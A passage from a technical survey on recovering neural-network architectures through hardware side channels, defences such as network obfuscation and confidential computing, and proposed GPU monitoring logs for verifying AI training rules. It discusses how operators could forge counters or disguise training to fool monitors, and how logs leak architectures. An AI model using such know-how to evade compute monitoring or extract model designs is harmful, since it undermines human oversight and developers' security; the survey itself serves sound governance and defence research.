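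*DNN-Alias* (2023) applies a similar idea within one network, making all its layers leave similar traces. It splits some layers and adds others, then searches for the combination that confuses an attacker most without exceeding a limit on extra running time. In tests on 700 random networks on Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti GPUs, existing attacks couldn't recover the original architectures accurately. The defence might help less with a language model, whose layers are already nearly identical. An observer who can find one repeating unit can count the rest, so the defence would have to disguise the steps inside each layer too.

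Adding random traffic is a simpler defence but a much weaker one. Hu and colleagues found that fake reads and writes only slightly reduced the accuracy of the layer sequences their attack recovered. They suggested instead faking a write followed by a read of the same address, which would make unconnected layers look connected.

### Altering the network but not its output

Li, He and colleagues (2021), in *NeurObfuscator*, changed the network instead of the hardware. Their software rewrites a network so that it gives the same answers but runs a different set of kernels. These are the changes it uses to disguise the sequence of layers, with the extra time each adds to the layer it alters:

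| Change | Why the output stays the same | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Split a layer in two | The results are joined again | 21–27% |
| Split a layer in four | The results are joined again | 38–49% |
| Run normalisation and ReLU as separate kernels | The calculations don't change | 14–15% |
| Insert a layer after another | It passes its input on unchanged | 39–89% |
| Add a side branch with all weights zero | It adds zero to the result | 70–130% |

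Other changes disguise a layer's dimensions, for example by surrounding each filter with zeros to make it look larger. If the 5×5 filters in AlexNet's second layer were padded to 7×7, an observer would count 1,204,224 weights instead of 614,400. Dividing by the 96 input grids gives F² × D_out = 12,544. With the output size and the half-width limit from the earlier calculation, the only solution is 256 filters of 7×7. The observer would then have one wrong candidate instead of two candidates to choose between. But the layer would also need 878 million multiplications instead of 448 million, so padding every layer would be impractical.

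To test the tool, Li and colleagues first built the attack they wanted to defeat. They profiled 12,000 random image networks on two Nvidia GPUs and trained predictors on the results. For networks that take larger images, predictors given only each kernel's running time had an error of 18% to 30% in the layer sequence. Adding the amounts of data read from and written to off-chip memory reduced the error to between 3% and 4%, and adding cache counters brought it below 0.5%. But these figures come from networks produced by the same generator as the training data. On VGG-19, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, only the predictors with cache counters worked well, so Li and colleagues used those to evaluate the defence.

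The tool then tried combinations of changes, kept the ones that misled the predictors most within a time limit, and repeated this for about 20 rounds. With 2% extra running time, the predicted sequence for ResNet-18 needed 44 corrections, although the network has only about 18 layers by the paper's count. In a separate test on a layer with 64 input grids and 128 filters, the attack estimated 207 input grids and 93 filters.

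The added running time for ResNet-18 looks almost too low. An average layer takes about 5.6% of the running time of an 18-layer network, so splitting just one such layer into four would account for the whole 2%. The tool must have altered mostly quick layers, or else its changes also caused the predictors to make errors on layers it left alone. The predictors were trained only on unaltered networks, and an attacker who knew about the defence could train on altered ones.

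*NeuroUnlock* (2022) trained a model to undo the changes that the obfuscation makes to a sequence of layers, which works because the changes are predictable. The paper also proposes a less predictable method, ReDLock, and reports that it is 2.16 times as resilient to this attack. That gain is modest, and it is weak evidence of how ReDLock would fare against an attack designed for it.

A defence that hides a network's architecture can still give the attacker a useful false one. *ObfuNAS* (2022) points out that earlier work ignored how well the false architecture performs. If the attacker trains it and gets a classifier at least as accurate as the original, the defence has hidden the original design without protecting its commercial value.

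Jain and colleagues shuffle a language model's weights within and between layers and scatter them across the GPU's memory, and they report speeds close to normal. This should make a stolen copy of the memory hard to piece together. But the GPU still has to read the weights it needs, so shuffling doesn't change the number of bytes it reads per token. They say they aim to make theft more expensive, not impossible.

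### Compiled and fused networks

Ordinary compilers may already provide some of this protection. A compiler such as TVM fuses some of a network's operations and reorganises others to make it run faster on a particular chip, and the resulting kernels look different from those in the early attacks. Mindgard, an AI security company, describes research that uses TVM as a defence for this reason. The optimised kernels made attacks like Hu and colleagues' less effective and also ran faster.

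Compiler optimisations aren't designed to be unpredictable. When Li and colleagues had TVM tune the same convolution with 200, 400 and 800 trials, it chose the same kernel design every time, with nearly the same running time and memory reads. An attacker who has the compiler can therefore produce as many optimised examples as they need.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used such examples to attack optimised networks in *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks*. They agree that earlier attacks fail on networks with fused operations. Their first model learns from GPU traces which operations TVM tends to fuse, within and across layers, and uses this to estimate the operations in a new trace. A second model learns how operations follow one another and works out the sequence of layers. The method outperformed earlier attacks and worked on both image classifiers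 and recurrent networks, an older design for text and speech.

This answers most of the objection, though a layer sequence is not a full architecture, and the attack isn't designed to recover the layers' dimensions. Optimisation also affects how much leaks. *CVS* (2026), a study of small devices, found that the same operation can use shared memory differently depending on how the compiler handles it, which changes the results of attacks. It proposes a score that would let developers take this into account when they compile a network. So compiling a network makes an attack harder, but mainly for attackers who trained on the wrong software. ModelSpy had the same weakness, and training on both software libraries largely fixed it.

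### Confidential computing on current GPUs

Confidential computing is the protection that companies can buy for large models. In Nvidia's version, a virtual machine in an encrypted part of the main processor's memory works with one or more GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the GPU encrypts everything it exchanges with the main processor and blocks outsiders from reading its memory. Blackwell also encrypts traffic between GPUs over NVLink, which Hopper servers leave unencrypted.

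When Nvidia introduced the feature on the H100 in 2023, however, it said that HBM "is not encrypted" because it considered memory inside the package safe from everyday physical attack tools. Jain and colleagues say that on both Hopper and Blackwell, hardware controls who can read this memory, but the weights are stored in readable form. Encrypting the memory would do little to hide the architecture, because the addresses would still be visible.

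Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) say in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that opening the package to probe HBM carries a high risk of destroying the chip. On current AI accelerators, the packaging may therefore protect memory traffic better than any of the defences above, without slowing the accelerator. It does not protect the links that leave the package, and encrypting those links still leaves some information visible. According to the paper's slides, Nvidia encrypts the content of certain control messages between the driver and the GPU but not the data describing the message queue.

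Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, write that Nvidia explicitly excludes advanced physical and side-channel attacks. But in Nvidia's documents, Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only "sophisticated physical attacks" and attempts to make the system unavailable. They also describe measures against two side channels. Confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters, and it limits what the server's remote-management chip can read to the general health of the card. They describe no protection against someone who measures power draw or radio emissions, or who times the model's answers. It would be fairer to say that Nvidia closes a few specific side channels and doesn't promise to protect against the rest.

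Confidential computing adds far less overhead than ORAM. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that a 397-billion-weight Qwen model on Blackwell Ultra GPUs lost between 1.0% and 7.5% of its throughput, with an average loss of 3.9% across 14 settings. The advertised "98% of performance" is therefore close to the best case. Jain and colleagues estimate that enclaves add a delay of 10% to 20% and say that most models run without this protection. Their estimate may be higher than NVIDIA's partly because of the workload, since NVIDIA found that small pieces of work slow down more than large ones.

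### The conflict with monitoring

A defence that hides a network's architecture from attackers can also hide it from a verifier, because if two architectures produce exactly the same record, nobody can tell them apart from that record alone. Monfared and colleagues write that monitoring for AI governance needs reliable information about how GPUs are used, but must not reveal sensitive architectures or data. They add that a GPU's operator can currently reset, forge or suppress its counters.

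Nvidia's full confidential mode turns off the performance counters because a spy could use them, which also denies them to a verifier. A separate developer mode turns them back on, but Nvidia says it disables security protections. Neither mode is designed to give only one authorised outsider access to the counters.

The severity of the conflict depends on where the verifier's measurements come from. ORAM changes addresses on their way to memory, so a trusted log recorded before that step could still contain the original addresses. When the network itself has been rewritten, the chip runs the altered kernels, so even a completely accurate log can mislead the verifier about the original design.

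How much padding hinders a verifier also depends on what the verifier needs to know. Padding only adds traffic, so the padded total is still an upper limit on the weights a chip has read from off-chip memory. That limit could be enough to check a rule about maximum model size, even if the number of layers and their dimensions stay hidden. Checking a rule about the model's design would require other evidence.

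The accelerator described in GuardNN can sign hashes, short digital fingerprints, of the input, output, weights and sequence of instructions. A verifier who had already approved a particular model could use these to check that the chip ran that model, without relying on the chip's traffic. But a hash doesn't reveal a model's size or structure, so someone the developer trusts would first have to inspect the model itself.

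## What monitoring logs would record, and trials of such logs

To check whether a developer is following a rule on AI training, a verifier needs a record of what the developer's chips have done. GPUs already measure their own activity, but those measurements are meant for the owner, who can change them. Researchers have proposed ways to produce records that an outsider could trust, from a running total of bytes to a small processor that monitors memory, but most are still designs. Trials so far have used either the measurements that ordinary GPUs already provide or puzzles that need no GPU measurements.

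### What GPUs report today

All Nvidia GPUs since the Pascal generation of 2016 report nine basic measurements through NVML, the company's management library. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) lists them as processor utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, processor and memory clock speeds, and the data rate over the PCIe link in each direction. Reading all nine once a second doesn't measurably slow the GPU.

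None of the nine figures counts memory traffic. Memory utilisation is the share of time the GPU spent reading or writing its off-chip memory, so it does not convert reliably into bytes. DCGM, Nvidia's cluster-management software, adds figures such as tensor core activity and the amount of data passing over NVLink.

Performance counters give finer measurements. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 already counts arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and the data sent over NVLink and PCIe. Developers normally read these counters with Nvidia's Nsight profilers. One Nsight profiler supplied ModelSpy's memory-activity traces at 10,000 readings per second, and another, Nsight Compute, gives separate totals for each kernel. Some of AMD's reconfigurable chips also have counters in the controller for their high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and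 AMD's *High Bandwidth Memory HBM Monitor* can read and export them in real time. Ordinary hardware can therefore already count HBM traffic, although these AMD chips are not the kind that run the largest models.

Cloud providers keep much coarser records for billing, such as how many chips a customer used, what type, and for how long. Ansari rates these records as usable for monitoring now, but says the on-chip meters that treaties would need "require R&D".

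The laws that Ansari reviewed in April 2026 rely on developers' own reports. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but the government revoked it in January 2025. The UK's system was voluntary. None of the three had an independent technical way to check the reported figures, such as a log of memory traffic.

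### Secure meters and weight snapshots

How much a log must record depends on what the verifier wants to know. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, start with compute accounting, which measures how much computing a developer has used. Distinguishing AI training from other work requires more information, and checking which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran certain safety tests, requires still more.

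They propose secure meters for compute accounting. These would count much the same things as today's performance counters, including bytes moved to and from memory, arithmetic operations, instructions and tensor core use. Unlike a performance counter, a secure meter couldn't be reset by the owner. The chip would sign each total with a private key that never leaves it, and the verifier would check the signature with the matching public key.

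O'Gara and colleagues reproduce a 2024 list by Kulp and others of what each meter would pick up. The volume of memory transfers reflects weights, training batches and data passed between layers. NVLink traffic points to training or inference spread over several chips, and PCIe traffic points to saving copies of a model or loading data.

A meter could be very coarse. It could be used for licensing, with the chip working until it has used up an allowance and then needing a new licence. An H100 reading at full speed would use up an allowance of one exabyte of memory transfers in about three and a half days, and the regulator would learn one number in that time. Petrie, one of the researchers behind the proposal, has argued for counting clock cycles instead because they are easier to track and harder to tamper with. Clock cycles would also reveal much less about a model, because a chip at a fixed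 clock speed runs the same number per second for any network, while the number of bytes transferred depends on the network.

Under Shavit's 2023 proposal, as O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the developer would instead keep "training transcripts" that include snapshots of the model's weights, saved during training. Each snapshot of the 8-billion-weight Llama model would take up 16 gigabytes. An ordinary model file gives the dimensions of every matrix, so a snapshot in that form would reveal the architecture. The architecture would stay secret only if the verifier received something less revealing, such as a hash of the snapshot, or examined the snapshot inside a facility that the developer also trusted.

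O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether a monitor could classify a chip's work from performance counters alone or would have to inspect the GPU's memory, which holds the weights and whatever users have typed. They warn that the risk to confidentiality grows with the monitor's access. They also argue that if developers learned of one another's breakthroughs through a monitoring scheme, or merely feared that rivals might learn of theirs, they could feel pressure to move faster, although most such schemes are meant to reduce that pressure.

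### A monitor beneath the memory

*Guaranteeable Memory*, a June 2025 workshop paper by Petrie, proposes the closest thing to a full log of memory traffic. Petrie would put a small open-source chip, the "guarantee chiplet", under the HBM stacks, where it could observe memory traffic directly. The chiplet could then verify what the accelerator had done by taking snapshots of memory, recording the GPU's instructions, or rechecking a random sample of the calculations and data transfers.

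This paper seems to be the original source of the specific design, which it presents as new. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) credits such chiplets to Petrie and to a 2024 report on governable chips by Aarne, Fist and Withers. An intermediate version appeared in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, April 2025), which listed future HBM among the places where a monitoring processor could go. Petrie and Aarne liked HBM because every leading accelerator uses it, few companies can make it, and the same design could work with different makers' accelerators. HBM at the time had little or no programmable logic, but the companies that design it were trying to add some.

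A chiplet in that position couldn't realistically send a verifier a log of every memory access. If each access moved 64 bytes and took up 8 bytes in the log, an H100 at full bandwidth would produce about 420 gigabytes of log per second. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor do the checking on the device and issue a signed certificate that the work met the agreed conditions. The owner could choose whether to share the certificate. The processor would need only about half a percent of a Blackwell GPU's computing power to recheck the work of one of the GPU's 192 processing units.

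Under this arrangement, the chiplet still has access to the secret and to more information than any attacker had in the earlier experiments, so the developer has to trust its design and software. Petrie and Aarne want both to be open to inspection, and they would let new checking software run only if enough of the parties named in advance had approved it. A developer with a veto could block an update that would send out more than a certificate.

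Time is the bigger obstacle. Petrie and Aarne wanted monitoring ready for large data centres by 2027, but they estimated that changes built into accelerators would take one to four years to reach all the leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, the process would have run until at least the end of 2028. A prototype of their wider scheme exists, but it measures only power.

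They therefore also consider devices that an operator could add to existing machines. One would plug into a spare PCIe slot and take snapshots of the GPU's memory, but it would not log the GPU's own reads and writes. Nvidia's confidential computing currently blocks such access, and a sophisticated operator might be able to feed the device false data.

### Records made outside the chip

A verifier who doesn't trust the chips at all can watch what goes in and out of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies), and the other three rely on technical records.

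In the on-chip layer, built-in security features would log traces of each chip's activity. Baker and colleagues think this could give the clearest view, but it depends on chips from suppliers that the other side may not trust. Network taps, the second layer, would copy the data that chips exchange, including the kernels sent to them, and check it against the work the developer had declared. The third layer would use sensors for power and similar quantities to estimate how much computing a site had done. Small clusters that both sides had physically secured would then rerun part of the declared work to check whether the declaration was accurate and added up to the total.

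Cankaya and colleagues move the tap to the edge of the data centre. Their device computes a hash of everything that enters or leaves and sends the verifier only the hashes. The verifier can later pick any hash, and the developer must then reproduce the matching data in a secure facility. If a fraction p of the records is false, checking k of them at random catches at least one with probability:

- 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

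With 3,200 checks, the verifier would have a 96% chance of catching a developer who had falsified one record in a thousand. For a data centre of 100,000 Hopper GPUs, the developer would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The researchers estimate that this storage would cost less than 1% of what the data centre costs. The hashes contain no information about layers or memory traffic, but the secure facility would need the model's architecture because it has to run the model again to reproduce the data.

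These are the main proposals that would produce a log or something like one:

| Proposal | Quantity recorded | Resolution | Who reads it | What leaves the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure meters, O'Gara and colleagues | Bytes, operations, instructions | Total per licence or reporting period | Regulator or auditor | Signed totals |
| Memory chiplet, Petrie | Memory traffic; possibly memory contents and instructions | Potentially every access | Software on the chiplet | A signed statement, depending on the type of check |
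| On-chip logs, Baker and colleagues | Traces of the chip's activity | Not fixed | A confidential analysis system | Depends on where the analysis runs |
| Network taps, Baker and colleagues | Data exchanged between chips | Potentially every message | A confidential analysis system | Data that the chip sends anyway |
| Power sensors, Baker and colleagues | Power and similar quantities | Depends on the sensor | A confidential analysis system | No data |
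| Data-centre hashes, Cankaya and colleagues | Hashes of incoming and outgoing data | One hash per group of network packets | Verifier | Data that the chip sends anyway |

### Telling training from other work

Some rules would limit training but allow inference, which is the use of a finished model. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the nine NVML measurements are enough to distinguish training from inference on a GPU. They made 1,404 recordings on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, taking one reading per second. The training runs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights. The other recordings included chatbots answering prompts, physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs.

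The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows, each containing 270 numbers. From these they calculated features such as the average power, how much the signals varied and whether they repeated at regular intervals. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then labelled each window as training or not. The researchers used all the windows from each run either to build the forest or to test it.

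The forest labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others. Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy. The researchers also built the forest from recordings of eight of the nine GPU models and tested it on the ninth, and its accuracy was above 99% whichever model they left out.

A false-alarm rate of 3.1% would still cause trouble on a large scale. One GPU produces 2,880 half-minute windows a day, so a GPU running only inference would set off about 88 false alarms daily if the errors were spread evenly. A verifier could wait for many flagged windows in a row before acting. This would remove most false alarms if the errors were random, but not if they came mainly from a few kinds of work that always look like training.

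Rahman and Tajdari explain the result partly by energy use. Inference needs only a forward pass, in which the network processes its input. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy for the same number of tokens. But the nine measurements don't include the number of tokens, and a GPU with three times as much work may run for three times as long at the same power. Changes in the measurements over time must therefore account for a good part of the accuracy.

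The recordings were also short, averaging less than three minutes, while large training runs last for weeks or months. Longer recordings should help a verifier. A more serious gap is that the paper's categories of ordinary training don't include reinforcement learning, now a large part of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, and the developer uses scores for these answers to update the weights. Much of the time goes to writing answers, when the readings would probably look like inference. When training was deliberately disguised, the classifier detected at least 90% of it for 15 of 20 families of tricks it hadn't seen before, but only 43% for the hardest.

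All of this assumes the readings are genuine. A developer who controls the software could falsify them, so Rahman and Tajdari say a real system would need a tamper-resistant way to read the measurements, a signed channel to the verifier, and proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring software.

### Checking a claimed model size

sept-usc's *Wave*, presented at the ASPLOS computing conference in March 2026, uses much more detailed records to check the size of a model. A customer who pays for a large model, for example, might want to know that the provider isn't quietly running a smaller one. Wave reads performance counters for each kernel with Nsight Compute and compares the bytes loaded and the operations performed with the values that the claimed size implies.

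In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, for example, the matrices for queries, keys and values have 4,096 × 6,144 weights in all, so at two bytes per weight the GPU loads 50.3 megabytes for them in every layer. If the provider had substituted a model with the same proportions but a width of 3,072, the GPU would load only 28.3 megabytes. The number of operations per token would fall by the same proportion. The number of times the pattern repeats gives the number of layers.

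A solver then looks for any architecture below the agreed minimum size that would also fit the readings. The code tests this with two different minimums. The first is 75% of the model's real size, so the model is large enough, and it is a false positive if the solver finds a fitting architecture below the minimum. The second is 125% of the real size, which makes the model too small, and the solver misses a violation if it finds no such architecture. For the Llama model, the two minimums would be 6 billion and 10 billion weights. The tests cover versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen on the RTX 4090, the RTX 5080 and the H100. A similar procedure checks whether a model exceeds an agreed maximum.

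Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave identified model families with 87% to 93% accuracy. Identifying a model's family is a different task from checking its size, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the size check is wrong.

They also put the extra running time at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a one-second task would take between 13 and 54 seconds. That is too slow for a profiler to run all the time, but Wave's test data for minimum size consist of only two generated tokens per model, and the check uses only the second. If a provider profiled one token in a thousand, even the highest overhead would add only about 5% to the total time. This sampling would work only if the provider could not predict which tokens the verifier would choose.

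Wave is meant to protect privacy and doesn't need to read the weights or the users' text. But its readings come close to describing the architecture, because the solver works by listing what could have produced them. An attacker would run the same search, for a different purpose, to build a set of candidate architectures. The customer or regulator can get a plain yes or no, but whoever runs the solver could learn much more about the architecture.

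### Timed challenges in place of counters

Rahman and Tajdari rely on hardware that protects the readings. Monfared and colleagues assume that no such hardware exists and that the operator may have altered both the GPU and the computer that controls it. Their verifier sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and times the response, without using the GPU's counters. A GPU that is busy with other work should take longer to answer.

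They tried four kinds of puzzle, each aimed at a different part of the chip:

| Puzzle | What the GPU must do | What the time indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Try inputs until one gives a hash below a set value | Whether many cores are free to work in parallel |
| Verifiable delay function | Carry out a long chain of steps, each of which needs the last result | Whether the GPU worked without interruption |
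| Matrix multiplication | Multiply large matrices that the verifier has just made up | Whether the tensor cores are free |
| Memory residency | Compute a hash over a large amount of data | Whether the data are in the GPU's own memory |

Matrix multiplication is the puzzle most like AI work, and checking the answer takes far less computation than producing it. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications. The verifier can test the result with about 50 million, by comparing a random combination of its rows or columns with the same combination computed from the original matrices.

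The memory test works because a GPU can read its own memory much faster than it can fetch data from the main processor's memory. An H100 can read its 80 gigabytes of HBM in about 24 milliseconds. Fetching the same amount from the main processor's memory over a PCIe link at 64 gigabytes per second would take 1.25 seconds. A GPU that had filled part of its memory with a secret model couldn't also hold all of the test data there, so it would have to fetch the rest over the slower link, causing a detectable delay.

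For a continuous check, the verifier sends puzzles at regular intervals and averages the response times. If the agreement requires at least λ solutions per second, the average must not exceed 1/λ seconds. The log contains one response time per round, and the GPU sends out only a hash of its answers.

Monfared and colleagues ran the puzzles alongside work such as language-model inference, and they report that changes in timing revealed meaningful patterns of use. The timing shows how busy a GPU is but does not identify the work it is doing. The researchers call these measurements indicators, not proofs, and do not claim that the method would withstand every determined operator. The puzzles also use power and computing time that the owner would want for other things.

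The method resembles the spy program that Kim and colleagues used to identify networks from delays to the program's own work. A verifier who sent short puzzles often enough might be able to identify the developer's networks in a similar way. Limiting how often puzzles may arrive would therefore protect the developer as well as save power.

### Recognising training and recovering an architecture

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has two possible outputs, and neither reveals the number of layers or their dimensions. To work on unfamiliar models and GPUs, it has to rely on features that most training runs share and ignore the differences between architectures. The same was true of earlier classifiers. Ansari cites one that identified training with 95% accuracy across ten architectures.

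A log can reveal more than the answer someone draws from it. Rahman and Tajdari call their measurements "content-agnostic" and privacy-preserving because reading them doesn't involve access to weights, training data or the developer's settings. Maia and colleagues' magnetic sensor had no such access either, and it recovered whole architectures. The important difference is that their sensor took 47,000 readings per second, whereas at one reading per second an H100 generating text with the 8-billion-weight Llama model could go through about 7,700 layers between readings. Rahman and Tajdari didn't test whether such slow readings still reveal anything about the architecture.

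More detailed counters narrow the gap between the two tasks. *Reverse engineering the memory layout of GPU inference* describes a project that used raw performance events to reconstruct how a running model's data was laid out in GPU memory. The method is meant to work on any architecture. The same researchers had already done this on CPUs for models of many architectures and sizes. A memory map gives much more detail than a yes-or-no label, but it is still not a full list of layers.

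Chip designers face a similar problem, though no treaty is involved. They want to collect performance data from customers' GPUs to improve the next generation, but *Privacy-Preserving Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs* (2025) finds that existing tools give customers no privacy-preserving way to share it.

Petrie and Aarne propose checking the data on the device and releasing only the result. This might be possible before new memory chips are available if the verifier only needs to know whether a GPU is training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses 400 decision trees, which need very little computing. The prover could run it on a small processor in the same server and send one result every 30 seconds instead of 270 readings. The verifier would still need proof that the software was genuine and that the readings came from the right GPU.

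## How much architecture a memory-traffic log would give away

Nobody appears to have tried to reconstruct a large language model from the kind of log a verifier might keep. Any estimate of what such a log would reveal has to combine the traffic equations, which are exact but idealised, with evidence from successful attacks on smaller networks. How much the log would reveal depends mostly on its resolution, meaning how finely it divides the chip's activity.

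### From single accesses to job totals

Take the simplified transformer with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, writing one token at a time for one user. Each layer has 403 megabytes of weights. On a chip that reads 2 terabytes per second, a layer takes 0.2 milliseconds and a token takes 6.4. Calculation then gives the following for one chip:

| Log resolution | Entries per second | One entry covers | Log per day | What it would probably reveal |
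|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single access | 31 billion | 64 bytes | 22 petabytes | Nearly the whole architecture |
| Kernel | About 30,000 | One matrix | 41 gigabytes | Depth, width, feed-forward dimension |
| Millisecond | 1,000 | About 5 layers | 1.4 gigabytes | Weights read per token |
| Second | 1 | About 5,000 layers | 1.4 megabytes | Approximate size, with other records |
| Job | One in total | Everything | A few bytes | Approximate size, with a token count |

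The daily figures assume 8 bytes per entry for single accesses and 16 for the rest. The kernel count covers only the six matrix multiplications in each layer.

A log of individual memory accesses would contain everything that Hua and colleagues used to narrow AlexNet down to 24 architectures. No verifier could store the full log, which would grow by 22 petabytes per chip per day, but a 6.4-millisecond excerpt covering one token would be enough to show the architecture. That excerpt would record 201 million reads and take up 1.6 gigabytes. In a mixture-of-experts model, the addresses would also show which experts each token used. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites two studies that reconstructed users' text from expert choices, so the log could expose customers' text as well as the model's design.

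Memory-traffic totals for each kernel are small enough to store, and they preserve the order and size of the layers. For each layer in the example, the log would show four reads of 33.6 megabytes (queries, keys, values and output) and two of 134.2 megabytes (the feed-forward block), and this pattern would repeat 32 times per token. At 2 bytes per weight, a 33.6-megabyte matrix is 4,096 × 4,096, which gives the model's width. The feed-forward matrices are four times as large, so their other dimension is 16,384. A mixture-of-experts model scores the experts for each token with a small matrix that usually has one column per expert, so the size of that matrix would give the number of experts.

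Measurements support part of this calculation. Two of Hu and colleagues' size estimates for ResNet-18 were within 1% of the true values, which would be accurate enough to determine a transformer's exact width. Some details would stay hidden, because an attention step with 32 heads of 128 numbers moves as many bytes as one with 64 heads of 64, and swapping one activation function for another can leave the traffic unchanged.

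A log with one entry per millisecond would show almost constant traffic of 2 gigabytes per entry, perhaps with a short dip between tokens. Counting the dips gives the number of tokens, and dividing the total traffic by that number gives 12.9 gigabytes per token. A model with 128 layers of width 2,048 would produce the same traffic per token.

What an observer could learn also depends on how the log samples traffic. Averages over a millisecond smooth out the layers almost completely. Instantaneous snapshots taken every millisecond would instead fall at different points in the 6.4-millisecond cycle. Ten seconds would give 10,000 snapshots, or about 310 per layer, and an observer could sort them by their place in the cycle to build a detailed picture of the traffic for one token. This would work only if every token took very nearly the same time.

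Layers last much longer in training. In the earlier example, an A100 needs at least 5 milliseconds per layer for the forward pass and about twice as long for the backward pass, so a millisecond log would have five to ten entries per layer. The same log could therefore show the layers during training, which many proposed rules cover, even if it blurs them when a finished model generates an answer. Training also includes a weight update. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory bandwidth to limit its speed, so it should take longer for models with more weights.

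One-second averages hide the layers in both cases, and reading the sensor more often doesn't necessarily reveal them. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) notes that Nvidia's standard power reading is an average over one second, so polling it every 50 milliseconds gives only a smoothed curve. The researchers relied instead on a running total of energy, because subtracting two readings gives the energy used between them. With a running total of bytes, two readings taken one layer apart would similarly give the size of that layer, so an agreement would have to limit how often the verifier can read the meter as well as what the meter counts.

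Logs with infrequent readings can reveal a model's size without measuring traffic. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) describes 14 H100s in a working data centre that reported their status every 30 seconds. They were idle in 99.7% of the readings, but the readings still included memory use, which ranged from 3 megabytes to 77 gigabytes. Serving software often reserves spare memory for keys and values, which would hide the size of the weights. However, the weights usually load first, so a log might record memory use before that reservation. One feature in Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is the change in memory use during the first 30 seconds.

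An observer can calculate the weights read per token from a job's total memory traffic and token count if the model served one user at a time. If it served 64 users together, each read of the weights would produce 64 tokens, and the result would be 64 times too small. Counting arithmetic operations avoids this problem because the chip does about two operations per weight for each token, whatever the batch size, and about six in training. A developer who reports both the total training computation and the number of training tokens therefore reveals the approximate number of weights, or in a mixture-of-experts model the number that each token uses.

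### Why a log could leak more than an attack

An official log would have none of the interference that made the radio and cache attacks difficult. Each entry would belong to a known chip at a known time, and the exact byte counts would leave fewer candidate architectures.

A log would also run for months, so it would record the same model with short and long conversations, making it possible to separate traffic for the weights from traffic for the keys and values. It would also record traffic before and after a developer changed the design. Unlike a customer's timings, byte counts could distinguish a new kind of attention layer from faster chips, provided the new layer stores a different amount of data per token.

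Attackers usually see only one chip, but a large model runs on many. Logs from all the chips would show how the model is split across them, and adding up the sizes of the parts would give its total size. A verifier is likely to have all the logs, because work could be hidden in any gaps.

Other records can supply the missing numbers. *OmniPilot* (2026), which advises on which GPUs to use for a language model, already combines the speed, response times, power and GPU activity of each serving run with the scheduler's records of all users' jobs. The operators do this for their own planning and replace users' names with hashes. But joining a traffic log to records of tokens per second would give the bytes per token directly.

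Declarations that help a verifier also reduce uncertainty about the architecture. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computation a power reading could not rule out on an A100. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times what the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure fell to 0.059 when other restrictions applied and the verifier could also rerun the declared work under known conditions. Declaring the number format, for example, would reveal whether a layer is narrow with 16-bit weights or wide with 4-bit ones.

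### Why it could leak less

The attacks that recovered whole architectures had much more detail per layer than most proposed logs would provide. Xiao and colleagues averaged about 80 readings per layer. At one reading per second, no analysis could separate 5,000 layer runs that all look alike.

Most attacks also depend on familiar designs. Xiao and colleagues say that their method can reconstruct an architecture it has never seen only if the layer types and settings appear in its training data. Something as simple as a filter with an even width would be hard to identify. This limits the attack on layers that nobody else has built, which are the most valuable secrets. Depth and width are less protected, because the equations for them need no training data and a transformer has few unknowns.

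Commercial use would make the architecture even harder to infer from the coarser logs. The batch changes from one step to the next as users' requests start and finish, and the chip may process one user's prompt while generating another's answer. This changes the amount of key and value data and arithmetic, but not the size of the weight matrices, so it should hide the architecture much less in a kernel log than in a millisecond log.

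The value of a leak also depends on what outsiders already know. Ellis and colleagues could estimate depth and total weights using only the public interface, though typically with errors of around 50%. The total memory traffic for a job would improve the size estimate but reveal nothing about the layers. Totals for each kernel would add the feed-forward dimension and probably the order of different layer types, which no customer can measure.

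### One-second telemetry and the claim of privacy

Rahman and Tajdari call their nine one-second measurements "privacy-preserving". Gargiulo and Kulp use the same word for this kind of telemetry, measurements a chip reports about itself. Monfared and colleagues more cautiously list privacy leakage among the problems future monitoring schemes would have to address.

The label covers what a monitor can access but not what someone could infer from its readings. Kimpson and colleagues cite several attacks that recover architectures as "reasons for optimism" about monitoring, because they show that physical measurements contain information about the workload.

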